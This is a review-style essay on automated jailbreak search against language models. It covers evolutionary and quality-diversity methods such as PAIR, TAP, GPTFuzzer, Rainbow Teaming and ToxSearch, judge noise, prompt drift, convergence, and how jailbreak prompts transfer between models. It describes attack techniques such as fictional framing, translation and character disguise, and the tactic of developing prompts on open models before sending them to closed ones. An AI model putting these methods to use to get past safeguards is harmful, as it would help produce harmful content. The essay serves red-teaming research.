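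The judge's verdicts also vary by chance. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, collected ten verdicts from a judge on each result and counted a jailbreak only if all ten agreed. PAIR's success rate fell from 96% to 80%, and the drop across all the attacks and models they tested was between 12 and 24 points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so it came entirely from randomness in the judge's verdicts. Requiring ten successes during the search before accepting a prompt raised the share of prompts that later passed all ten verdicts by 12 to 30 points, as expected from the example above. The test set had only ten requests, so the exact figures are uncertain.

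Following whole lineages doesn't avoid these problems. Failure First, a red-teaming project, traced 39 descendants of ten seeds through four generations, the kind of record a study of inheritance needs. But its targets were so permissive that the seeds succeeded 91% of the time on average and every later generation scored 100%, leaving no room to see improvement or loss. It also graded answers by looking for refusal phrases, ran the search only once, and had no comparison group of prompts produced without selection. The project acknowledges all of these flaws in its report.

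### When one change undoes another

A prompt several generations down a line has been changed several times, and a later change may cancel an earlier one. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12 simple techniques, such as translating a request, disguising its characters or placing it in a story. They had a language model apply all 132 ordered pairs of techniques to each of 520 requests, and tried the results on three older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a DeepSeek model.

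Two separate tests checked whether both changes in a pair of techniques were still recognisable in the final prompt and whether the pair succeeded more often than either technique alone. Only 5% to 14% of the pairs, depending on the model, passed both tests. No pair outperformed both of its techniques on all three models.

Some changes erased others. When the first step disguised the characters in a request, the second step usually left no prompt that showed both changes. Changes to the argument, such as a false claim about what is ethical, survived much better.

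A child prompt can also visibly keep a change from its parent but lose the effect that made the parent work. Bugnot and colleagues describe a group of pairs of techniques in which both changes were recognisable in an average of 338 of the 520 prompts, yet those prompts succeeded only 0.76% of the time. Translation, one of the techniques in the group, had averaged about 12% across the three models when used alone.

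The strongest single technique, a fictional setting, succeeded on 47% to 70% of requests. Adding it after a weaker technique raised the weaker one's success rate, but the combination generally did worse than fiction alone. Comparing the child only with its weaker parent would show a large gain, even though the weaker technique had reduced the fictional setting's success rate.

Even 5% to 14% may be too high. Bugnot and colleagues counted any increase as an improvement, and with this many pairs some will show one by chance. They also calculated each pair's success rate only on prompts where both changes had survived, while the rates for single techniques covered all 520 requests. If changes survive more often on easier requests, the comparison favours the pairs.

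Crossover was nevertheless the best single operator in GPTFuzzer. The two results are compatible because Bugnot and colleagues measured how combinations perform without any selection, whereas a search can discard hundreds of bad combinations and build on the few that help.

### Losing the question

A descendant can also lose the original request while its success rate goes up. Selection speeds up this drift whenever the judge's score doesn't depend on that request.

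Suppose that each rewrite has a 10% chance of replacing a harmful request with an easier one, and that no later rewrite restores the original. A lenient judge passes 80% of the altered prompts and 10% of the faithful ones. In a first generation of 100 children, 10 are altered and 8 of those pass, along with 9 of the 90 faithful ones. Almost half of the survivors no longer contain the original request. If these survivors become the next parents, about 90% of the following generation's survivors will also lack it, while the program would record a rapidly rising success rate.

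Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, describe a later version of their search in which descendants can lose the question their lineage began with. An OpenAI moderation model scores the target's answer for illicit content, and the score doesn't depend on that question. One operator uses prompts from earlier generations as examples for the attacker. According to an appendix, every short first-generation child of this operator that survived to the end had replaced its parent's question with a different request.

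This finding covers only the short survivors of one operator in one generation, so it can't show how common drift was in the whole search. But the same kind of operator had the highest elite share in the original ToxSearch experiments. An attacker that can change the subject can pick one that scores well, so a descendant's success may have little to do with any technique it inherited.

The later study also shows that a prompt's topic can differ from those of its ancestors. Shelar and Desell tried to label the topics of 3,139 prompts using their wording and the seeds they descended from. They had to review 1,492 of them by hand because the two methods disagreed, the ancestry was mixed or the topic was new. Some of these cases are a normal result of crossover, which can combine parents with different topics.

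Whether drift counts as a loss depends on the purpose of the search. Shelar and Desell want any question that draws a harmful answer, so a new question is as good as the old one. PAIR and TAP start from a specific request, so a prompt that asks for something else fails regardless of how the target responds.

Even a small edit can change a prompt's meaning. Replacing one word with its antonym was among ToxSearch's most dependable operators, and it can reverse the meaning of a question while leaving nearly all the text unchanged. A program that measures drift by comparing wording would miss this. Comparing each child only with its parent can also miss drift, because many small shifts can add up to a different request. TAP's topic check avoids this by comparing every child with the original request.

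The way success is judged can hide drift. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack in which a program translated each request into languages with little training data and translated the answer back into English. Across three models, the attack's success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% according to the language-model judge, which looks for specific and convincing answers. On Vicuna, 31 of 50 selected responses had merely translated the request instead of answering it, apparently because the model took translation to be the task.

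In the same study, PAIR showed a similar gap on Llama 2, succeeding on 88% of requests by the refusal-phrase test and 8% by the language-model judge. PAIR has no topic check, so drift could explain the gap, but so could vague answers to faithful prompts. Nguyen and colleagues didn't separate the two, which would require a judge to assess the prompt as well as the response.

GPTFuzzer largely avoids the problem by mutating only the template and inserting the request unchanged. A descendant can still distract the target from the request but can't rewrite it. Yu and colleagues point out that a filter for the request's keywords can block the whole lineage, since the harmful request appears word for word in every prompt.

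## Why do families of prompts grow alike, and does enforced variety help?

A search that picks parents by score tends to fill its population with relatives of its best prompt. Under AutoDAN's selection rule, for example, a family that scores one point above the rest grows by a factor of about 2.7 relative to them in each generation. Suppose that one prompt in 100 starts such a family and that children score the same as their parents. Unless the family dies out early by chance, it will make up about 60% of the population after five generations and more than 99% after ten. The same effect occurs in GPTFuzzer, where the UCB selection rule concentrates on a few lineages.

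A population of near-copies can still have a high ASR, because one good trick often works on many requests. A developer therefore can't tell from the ASR alone whether the search found one weakness or many. In the PAIR experiments by Chao and colleagues, role-playing alone accounted for 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna, and the attacker needed its other two strategies for only six requests. PAIR's streams don't compete, so selection can't explain this, but it shows that a single strategy can produce most of the successes behind a high ASR. The count doesn't show whether the other two strategies would also have worked on many of the 82 requests. If so, training Vicuna to resist role-playing would leave most requests open to attack.

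### One prompt per cell

Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that differ in ways the researcher specifies. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied it to jailbreaks, using a method called MAP-Elites. Its archive is a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud, by ten attack styles, such as role-playing. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. A round has four steps.

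1. The program draws a parent at random from the whole grid and picks a different cell for the child, favouring cells whose current prompts do badly.
2. The attacker rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new style.
3. The program discards the child if its wording is too close to its parent's.
4. The target answers the child, and the judge compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The prompt that drew the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

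A child competes only with the prompt already in its cell, so an excellent role-playing prompt can't displace a mediocre one that relies on misspellings. But a prompt can have children in other cells, and the search did worse when every child had to stay in its parent's cell. It also did worse when the attacker ignored the grid and wrote each prompt from scratch. Prompts therefore seem to pass on something useful even when their children change topic and style.

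After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked on each of two small Llama models, and 98% worked on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These percentages aren't comparable with PAIR's success rates, which are shares of a fixed list of requests. Samvelyan and colleagues also ran both methods on the 100 JailbreakBench requests with the same attacker model. With Llama Guard as the judge, Rainbow Teaming jailbroke 41 requests and PAIR 11. With the benchmark's own classifier, the counts were only 7 and 1. Enforcing variety didn't make Rainbow Teaming less successful than PAIR, but the size of its advantage is uncertain, especially because the comparison counts the prompts each method produced, not the queries it used.

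### When the labels differ and the prompts don't

A full grid can still contain near-copies, because its categories overlap. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity filter in step 3, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording from 0 to 1, also rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Effective prompts had spread across the grid with small edits, so the search had converged even though every cell had a different label.

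Rainbow Teaming also chooses a cell for each child prompt before the attacker writes it, and no classifier checks whether the finished prompt fits. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) had models label the prompts afterwards, on a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 styles. By those labels, Rainbow Teaming's prompts covered only 40% to 66% of the cells, depending on the target.

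Their own method, QDRT, trains four attacker models and gives each a share of the attack styles. An attacker is rewarded only if its prompt draws a harmful answer and matches the assigned category and style. The table compares QDRT with three other methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The total is the sum of the harm scores (from 0 to 1) of the best prompt in each cell. The last column is calculated from the other two.

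| Method | Cells filled | Total score | Average per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 | 0.52 |
| REINFORCE, no variety objective | 58% | 64.2 | 0.72 |
| GFlowNets, varied wording and meaning | 74% | 80.2 | 0.70 |
| QDRT | 96% | 102.2 | 0.69 |

The comparison is unfair to Rainbow Teaming, which started from a weaker set of prompts than the other three. Those three have nearly the same average score per filled cell, so QDRT gained variety with almost no loss of quality. Its lead over GFlowNets also supports the argument by Wang and colleagues that prompts can differ in wording, or in embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), without using different kinds of attack.

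GPT-4.1 labelled the styles during training, so the attackers might have learned only to fit its labelling. Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the finished prompts. QDRT's total fell only from 102.2 to 96.2 and remained well ahead of the others. A second model could therefore also distinguish the styles, but two different styles may still exploit the same weakness.

The number of prompts is a poorer guide to variety. In *RainbowPlus*, Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) let each cell keep every prompt that scored above a threshold. Against Ministral-8B this produced 10,418 prompts on average, compared with Rainbow Teaming's 100, and the paper reports the same variety score, 0.84, for both. But the team calculated the RainbowPlus score from a version with one prompt per cell, because the calculation was too slow for the full set, so it is not known how many of the 10,418 prompts are closely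 related.

The results also depend heavily on the set-up. When Dang and colleagues reran Rainbow Teaming, its success rate was 54% to 64% on Ministral-8B and 3% to 14% on Gemma-2-9B, far below the original figures. They used different target models, half as many rounds and a much smaller attacker model. Any of these could explain the lower rates, including the smaller attacker, since the method relies on the attacker to write the varied prompts that the grid calls for.

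### Filled cells and weak points

Coverage, the share of cells filled, can count failed prompts as well as successful ones. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) compared MAP-Elites with PAIR and TAP on its own grid. On Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites filled 63% of the cells, PAIR 61% and TAP 42%. PAIR covered almost as much as MAP-Elites even though it has no mechanism for spreading out across a grid.

On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 395 cells and MAP-Elites only 227. However, 146 of the MAP-Elites cells passed the threshold for a failure of the model's safeguards, twice as many as PAIR's 73. *T-MAP* (2026), which describes a grid search against AI agents, acknowledges that coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity.

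Empty cells are hard to interpret too. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a search that filled 36 of the 216 combinations of strategy, encoding and prompt length, using a population of 30 over 30 generations. The other 180 may be empty because the models resist them or because the search never reached them.

### Grouping prompts by similarity

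Grids also require someone to define the categories in advance, so the search can't reserve a place for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. Dang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Speciation avoids it by grouping prompts by similarity.

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, added it to their earlier program, ToxSearch. The new version, ToxSearch-S, calculates the distance between two prompts as

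> d = 0.7 × d_text + 0.3 × d_response

where d_text compares the prompts' embeddings and d_response compares eight moderation scores for the target's answers. Each species has a leader, its highest-scoring member. A new prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the leader, and otherwise waits in a reserve pool, where it may later found a species of its own.

The program chooses parents by species instead of ranking the whole population. A species can keep at most 25 members, which limits how far one family can spread. If a species supplies parents for seven generations without improving, the program freezes it and stops breeding from it.

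Over five runs, the highest toxicity score was about 0.73 with speciation and 0.47 without. The median of the top ten prompts was 0.66 with speciation and 0.45 without, but the 95th percentiles were almost identical (0.30 and 0.31). Speciation seems to have raised the highest scores and made little difference elsewhere. A maximum from five runs is unreliable, though, because one lucky prompt can determine it.

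Shelar and Desell also argued that the species differed in behaviour and not just in wording, because their toxicity scores had different distributions. This is weak evidence. The program uses moderation scores to form the species, so some difference in scores is built in. Two species can also score differently because one uses a trick well and the other uses the same trick badly.

### Two measures and two ways of grouping

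In a larger follow-up test, Shelar and Desell compared two measures of similarity, each with two methods of grouping. The first measure uses embeddings:

> d = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The second uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. It averages the estimated probability of implication in both directions:

> d = 1 − [P(p implies q) + P(q implies p)] / 2

Leader-based grouping works much as it does in ToxSearch-S. Density-based grouping uses an algorithm called incremental DBSCAN, which joins prompts through chains of neighbours. If A is close to B and B is close to C, all three can end up in one species even if A and C are very different.

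The team first tried the four combinations on an archive of 3,139 prompts. They then ran each combination ten times from the same 50 seeds, with 2,000 evaluations per run, and did the same for ToxSearch without species. Llama 3.1 8B was both attacker and target, and a moderation model scored the answers for illicit content. In the table, the topic column comes from the archive and the other columns are medians from the runs.

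| Similarity | Grouping | Members on the wrong topic | Species | Largest species' share | Score of top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Leader | 0.14% | 89 | 4% | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Density | 1.7% | 55 | 21% | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 6.6% | 60.5 | 7% | 0.63 |
| Implication | Density | 80.6% | 2 | 99.5% | 0.80 |
| No species | – | – | – | – | 0.60 |

The two density-based versions have the highest median scores, but the runs varied too much to establish an advantage. With embeddings, density-based grouping raised the mean score of the top 50 by 0.050 (95% interval −0.113 to 0.215). With the implication measure, it raised the score by 0.156 (−0.004 to 0.315), and both intervals include zero. The two grouping methods also differ in which prompts they keep and use as parents, so even a clear gain wouldn't show that grouping caused it.

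Shelar and Desell found that variety among the top 50 prompts fell during the search in every configuration, as measured by a third model that had played no part in forming the species. Density-based grouping changed final variety by +0.049 with embeddings (interval −0.025 to 0.122) and by −0.023 with the implication measure (−0.113 to 0.066), so neither grouping method reliably slowed the decline. A likely reason is that speciation controls which prompts breed but reserves no places among the top 50, whereas a grid reserves a place for every category, however weak its best prompt.

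The number of species was a poor guide to quality. The version with a median of two species, one of which held nearly every grouped prompt, tied for the highest score. The version with 89 had a median of only two species whose best member scored at least 0.8. More species didn't consistently mean more varied top prompts either.

The grouping affected which prompts scored highest, even between two searches with the same median score. Among prompts scoring 0.9 or more, the embedding and density version had 21 species covering 20 of the seeds' topics. The implication and density version had 70 ungrouped prompts covering only seven topics, and 34 of them descended from a single seed. Part of this difference arises because the first count treats a whole species as one item, while the second includes every prompt separately.

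Prompts on 20 topics may still exploit fewer than 20 weaknesses, because a topic is what a prompt asks for, and one technique can work on many topics. Rainbow Teaming's second axis, attack style, comes closer to describing how a prompt gets past the safeguards. Shelar and Desell label prompts by topic but not by attack style.

### Choosing a strategy before writing the prompt

Another approach is to vary the strategies directly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, argue that automated attacks suffer from "strategy collapse", in which a program keeps using strategies that already work and stops searching for others. They have one component invent strategies and another turn them into prompts, so that success at writing prompts doesn't narrow the choice of strategy.

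The first component starts with 100 strategies written by a language model. For each one, the program learns a steering vector, which is a direction in the attacker's internal activations that makes it describe that strategy. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions c_i along which these vectors differ. The program makes a new vector by adding random amounts of each direction to the average vector μ:

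> v = μ + Σ w_i c_i, where w_i ~ N(0, λ_i)

Here λ_i is the variation along direction c_i in the original set. The attacker, steered by v, describes a new strategy. The second component, trained by reinforcement learning, combines that strategy with a request to write a prompt.

The 500 strategies that Liu and colleagues generated with STAR were more varied than those of AutoDAN-Turbo, an earlier method that builds a library of strategies. The average distance between strategies was 0.51 for STAR and 0.32 for AutoDAN-Turbo. STAR also succeeded on 77% of test requests against Llama-2-7B, compared with 45%.

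The second result doesn't seem to follow from the first. When the team increased the number of starting strategies from 20 to 100, the average distance rose from 0.18 to 0.50, but the success rate hardly changed (76% with 20, 79% with 50 and 77% with 100). Training the prompt writer mattered much more, since the same model succeeded on only 41% of requests when it worked from a few examples instead. The main test also used only the five best strategies, so the other 495 could not contribute.

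Liu and colleagues then used GPTFuzzer's mutations to improve STAR's strategies. The success rate rose and variety fell, as expected if selection causes convergence, because optimising only for the success rate doesn't reward variety.

### Telling a new weakness from a new wording

Two families of prompts that each succeed on 60 of 100 requests can together cover anywhere from 60 requests, if they succeed on the same ones, to all 100, if they overlap as little as possible. Union Coverage captures this difference, provided that the comparison accounts for the extra queries. It can still miss a distinct weakness when both families succeed on the same requests. Training the model to resist one family and then trying the other is a better test of whether they exploit different weaknesses.

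Samvelyan and colleagues came close to this. They ran Rainbow Teaming 15 times against Llama 2 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the grids, and tested it on the other three. The success rate of those 300 unseen prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. The separate runs had apparently found similar weaknesses, or at least ones that the same training could fix. But a new search against the trained model still reached 39%, so the 1,200 deliberately varied prompts hadn't exposed every weakness the method could find. A stricter test would hold out whole attack styles instead of whole grids, to show whether the styles exploit different weaknesses.

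Enforced variety is most likely to reveal new weaknesses when the categories describe how an attack works and an independent judge confirms that the prompts fit them. Prompts can differ in wording, embeddings or topic and still use the same technique. The best categories also differ between targets. The quality-diversity search over strategy, encoding and length found GPT-4o-mini more susceptible to hypothetical framing, and a Gemini model more susceptible to direct requests with disguised characters. A search that had converged on either approach would have missed the other model's main weakness.

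Variety can't make up for an attacker that is too weak for its target. In *Manifold of Failure*, no method, including MAP-Elites, found a cell above the failure threshold on GPT-5-Mini. RainbowPlus succeeded on only 6% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1 Nano, while AutoDAN-Turbo reached 20.5%.

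## Do prompts bred against one model work on another?

An attacker can develop prompts on an open model, where queries are cheap and no company monitors them, and send only the finished prompts to a closed model. How well this works depends on how often the prompts transfer, meaning that they also succeed on the closed model. To measure transfer, researchers take the prompts that succeeded on one model, the source, send them unchanged to a second model and count the successes.

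The transfer rate is a share of the prompts that worked on the original model, whereas an ordinary ASR is a share of all requests. Starting from the same 50 requests, TAP found working prompts for 45 on GPT-4, and 29 of those also worked on GPT-4-Turbo. PAIR found working prompts for 30, and 19 of those transferred. The transfer rates are almost equal (64% and 63%), but TAP's prompts worked on GPT-4-Turbo for ten more requests.

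### Results on older models

These figures come from Mehrotra and colleagues, who took prompts from three source models. The table shows the share that worked on each new model, with the number of prompts in parentheses.

| Method and source | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | PaLM 2 | Gemini Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, GPT-4-Turbo (42) | 79% | 0% | 57% | – | 81% | 24% | 74% | 14% |
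| TAP, GPT-4 (45) | 64% | 0% | – | 64% | 69% | 27% | 62% | 11% |
| TAP, Vicuna (49) | – | 0% | 14% | 33% | 41% | 24% | 55% | 8% |
| PAIR, GPT-4-Turbo (22) | 68% | 0% | 82% | – | 82% | 14% | 55% | 32% |
| PAIR, GPT-4 (30) | 77% | 0% | – | 63% | 63% | 30% | 50% | 23% |
| PAIR, Vicuna (47) | – | 0% | 17% | 23% | 21% | 15% | 34% | 4% |
| GCG, Vicuna (50) | – | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 4% | 0% |

None of the 285 prompts worked on Llama-2-7B, and nearly all direct attacks on that model by TAP and PAIR also failed. GCG's suffixes transferred worst, succeeding in none of 50 attempts on GPT-4.

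The judge, GPT-4, gave inconsistent verdicts, so Mehrotra and colleagues asked it ten times about each prompt and counted a success if any verdict was positive. This rule is lenient because it gave borderline answers ten chances to pass. Given the zeros for Llama-2, though, the judge seems to have rarely mistaken a plain refusal for a jailbreak.

Chao and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 requests and Llama Guard as the judge.

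| New model | PAIR prompts from GPT-4 | PAIR prompts from Vicuna | GCG suffixes from Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | – | 27% | 4% |
| Claude 1 | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro | 44% | 25% | 4% |

PAIR had succeeded on 48 requests against GPT-4, so the 2% for Llama-2 is a single prompt.

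### Why the direction matters

Prompts that TAP found on GPT-4 worked on Vicuna 64% of the time, compared with only 14% in the opposite direction. PAIR's prompts transferred just as unevenly in both studies.

A search stops at its first success, so a prompt found against a model that is easy to jailbreak may be only just good enough, and a more resistant model will refuse it. A search against the resistant model discards such prompts and continues until it finds a stronger one, which will often work on the easier model too.

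High transfer to a model that is easy to jailbreak can also mean very little. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that AutoDAN developed on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and that also drew an unsafe answer from OPT-125m, a model about 560 times smaller. If a model answers nearly everything, a prompt's success on it doesn't show that developing the prompt against another model helped. As with inheritance between parent and child prompts, testing this requires a comparable prompt with no earlier success.

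As a rough baseline, TAP sent GPT-4-Turbo about 1,125 queries over 50 requests and succeeded 42 times, or on 4% of queries. Prompts that had worked on Vicuna succeeded on GPT-4-Turbo 33% of the time, and those that had worked on GPT-4 succeeded 64% of the time. The true advantage of transferred prompts is smaller than the gap between these rates, because most of a search's queries go to the hardest requests, which lowers the baseline, and the ten verdicts raise the transfer rates. Even so, a prompt's success on Vicuna is probably some evidence that it will work on GPT-4-Turbo.

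Easy requests may explain part of PAIR's asymmetry. PAIR succeeded on 22 requests against GPT-4-Turbo and 47 against Vicuna, and Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that it jailbreaks only requests that are easy on any model. TAP succeeded on 45 requests against GPT-4 and 49 against Vicuna. These two sets must be nearly the same, so easy requests can't explain much of TAP's asymmetry.

How well a prompt transfers seems to depend on how similar the two models are, as well as on how strong the prompt is. TAP's GPT-4 prompts did much better than its Vicuna prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, but on PaLM 2 the success rates were close, at 27% and 24%. If the GPT-4 prompts were simply stronger, they should have had a clear lead there too. The pattern is less clear for PAIR, whose GPT-4 prompts did better than its Vicuna prompts on every model where both had any success.

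### Half the toxicity, or less than half lost

Shelar and Desell measured transfer with graded toxicity scores. They took 437 different high-scoring prompts that their toxicity search, ToxSearch, had evolved on Llama 3.1 8B and sent each one once to six other models. Llama's own answers had a mean toxicity of 0.342.

| New model | Mean toxicity | Fall from source | Invalid responses |
|---|---|---|---|
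| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.240 | 30% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.208 | 39% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.193 | 44% | 25.6% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.189 | 45% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.189 | 45% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.158 | 54% | 43.9% |

The paper contradicts itself about which models kept the most. Its abstract names Qwen and Mistral, while its introduction and conclusion say that transfer was strongest within the Llama family. The measured means support the abstract. (The results passage gives both Llama 3.2 figures under the name of the 1B model, but a later sentence identifies the 3B model as the one with the lowest mean.)

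The invalid responses, which Shelar and Desell treat as refusals, complicate this ranking. If a refusal scores close to zero, the answers Llama 3.2 3B gave must have averaged about 0.28, which is higher than Qwen's mean. Shelar and Desell suggest that the smaller Llama models refused more and gave milder answers, but refusals alone could explain the low means. The prompts may have transferred quite well within the family when the model answered.

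The overall loss is probably also smaller than it looks, because the search kept some prompts that scored well by luck, which inflated the source scores. Sending the same 437 prompts to Llama 3.1 8B again would give a fairer and probably lower baseline.

### Selecting for transfer

Yu and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer against ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B together, and added a new template to the pool only if it worked for at least one request on every model. They tested each template with 100 requests on each model, or 300 queries in total, so their budget of 80,000 queries covered about 266 templates.

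The rule excludes templates that depend on a quirk of one model, but it doesn't require them to work equally well on all three. A template that worked on every request with ChatGPT and Vicuna but on only one request with Llama-2 would score 67% and rank above a template that worked on 60% of requests with each model.

The team then tried the five best templates on 100 new requests and nine models that the search hadn't used. At least one of the five worked on about 95% of requests for PaLM 2, 90% for Claude 2, 80% for Llama-2-70B and just over 60% for GPT-4 and Bard. PAIR's and TAP's prompts had transferred to PaLM 2 at most 30% of the time, and none of PAIR's had transferred to Claude 2. But 82% of the prompts that PAIR found on GPT-4-Turbo had worked on GPT-4, a higher rate than GPTFuzzer's. The studies used different judges, and the comparison also favours GPTFuzzer because it had five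 attempts at each request and started from hand-written templates already known to be useful. The best of those templates came second on the commercial models without any evolution. Yu and colleagues didn't run the same test on templates bred against a single model, so their results don't show how much the three-model rule contributed.

Optimising an attack against more models doesn't always help it transfer. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) optimised attacks against one, three, five or seven image classifiers at a time, and the number made no apparent difference to transfer. Their classifiers had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting points, so one already represented the rest. Selecting prompts that work on several models should help more when those models refuse for different reasons.

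### An updated model is a new target

When a company updates a model, existing prompts must transfer to the new version to keep working. A hand-written template stopped working after an update to GPT-3.5, and Yu and colleagues then repaired it by adding text. An update can therefore block a template without blocking variants made from it, but one template can't show how often this happens.

Mehrotra and colleagues report a larger test of the same kind. Of the 42 prompts that TAP found on GPT-4-Turbo, 34 still worked on its successor, GPT-4o, as did 18 of PAIR's 22. GPT-4o was also easier to attack directly (TAP succeeded on 94% of requests, against 84% for GPT-4-Turbo), so the test shows that most prompts transferred to a model that was less resistant to TAP.

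Mehrotra and colleagues also suspect that updates weakened GCG, because its suffixes transferred to GPT models less often than earlier papers had reported. The version dates don't fit this explanation well for GPT-3.5, because Mehrotra and colleagues saw 4 of 50 suffixes work on the June 2023 version, while Chao and colleagues saw 57% work on the later November version. Differences in the requests, the suffixes or the judges are a more likely cause.

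An attack may still work after a model is lightly retrained. Gupta and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved it at several stages, producing 13 closely related versions. Attacks optimised on one version consistently worked on others, often as well as on the original. None of this training was meant to block the attacks, so the result applies more to routine updates than to safety fixes.

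### Overfitting to the source

Chao and colleagues believe that PAIR's prompts transfer because they rely on meaning, and that models trained on similar data are vulnerable to the same kinds of persuasion. This fits GCG's poor results, since its suffixes have no ordinary meaning, but it doesn't explain why meaningful prompts often fail too.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, propose that the search overfits by adjusting a prompt to details of the source model that other models don't share. They removed one part of a prompt at a time and measured how much this changed the model's interpretation of the user's intent. In their example, a GCG suffix accounted for 63% of the total effect on the source model, Llama-2-7B, but only 35% on Llama-2-13B. The share for the text that PAIR had added fell from 67% to 43%. The words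 that revealed the harmful request had more influence on the larger model, which refused.

Swapping the two halves of the GCG suffix also lowered its success rate on the source model from 63% to 40%. The suffix therefore depends on its exact sequence, as we would expect if it were overfitted to that model.

Lin and colleagues then designed an attack, Perceived-importance Flatten (PiF), which replaces neutral words with synonyms instead of adding a long text. They report that the importance of words in PiF's prompts changed between models about a fifth as much as in PAIR's and a seventh as much as in GCG's. But this measure adds up the changes over all tokens, and PiF's prompts are much shorter, so some of the difference is due to length.

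Lin and colleagues' transfer results also raise a problem for the theory. They developed GCG and PAIR prompts on Llama-2-7B for 520 requests and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. They also had GPT-3.5 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

| New model | GCG success | GCG harm | PAIR success | PAIR harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.4% | 1.05 | 56.2% | 1.52 |
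| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% | 1.05 | 67.3% | 2.42 |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.3% | 3.23 | 79.6% | 1.89 |
| Mixtral-7B | 96.1% | 3.24 | 81.8% | 2.29 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 1.80 | 85.6% | 2.16 |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 1.53 | 72.1% | 1.77 |

The GCG suffixes developed on Llama-2-7B failed on a larger Llama-2 model but succeeded on Vicuna and Mixtral. If they had merely overfitted to the source model, they should have failed on Mixtral too. The new model's resistance seems to matter more here than its similarity to the source. PAIR's high success rates come mostly from the refusal-phrase test, since the average harm score never exceeded 2.42.

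### Shared behaviour or shared representations

Gupta and colleagues explain transfer by where an attack acts. Suppose a network turns an input x into an internal representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and computes its output from that:

> f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network uses φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Its representation is different, but Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so both networks give the same output for every x. An attack that changes x therefore affects both equally. An attack that adds the same δ directly to each representation changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), and these amounts can be quite different.

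If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack on the first network, the effect on the second is zero on average, and its typical size relative to the original effect is about

> √(2 / (πH))

With H = 4,096, that is 1.2%.

The experiments broadly agree with this. Gupta and colleagues optimised "soft prompts", which are strings of numbers fed into a language model in place of words. These almost never worked on independently developed models, but they worked well between the 13 related versions, whose representations were nearly identical. Text suffixes optimised on two models that accept both images and text had success rates of up to 100% on some of 14 other models and 0% on others. They tended to do better on models built from the same language model.

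The proof explains why text can transfer at all, but it assumes two models that behave identically. Real models differ, and the range from 0% to 100% in the paper's own experiment shows how much those differences matter. PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer all produce text prompts, so the distinction between text and internal attacks can't explain why only some of those prompts transfer.

The best evidence on transfer between models comes from *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025). They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 open models. A prompt's strength on the source model was the average judge score of its ten answers. The prompt counted as a success on the new model if its best answer from that model scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

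To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which 100 others each model represented as most similar to each prompt. If G and G′ are the two resulting sets of pairs, then

> similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

Angell and colleagues found that the more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had weak transfer by this measure, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The measure reflects how well results on the source model rank prompts for the target, and some of that accuracy comes from requests that are easy on every model.

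They also changed the similarity experimentally by training a source model to imitate another model's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. The training data included the source's own refusals, to preserve its safeguards, but none of the other model's answers to harmful requests. In one case, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the retrained source then worked better on the imitated model, as did new attacks optimised on the retrained source.

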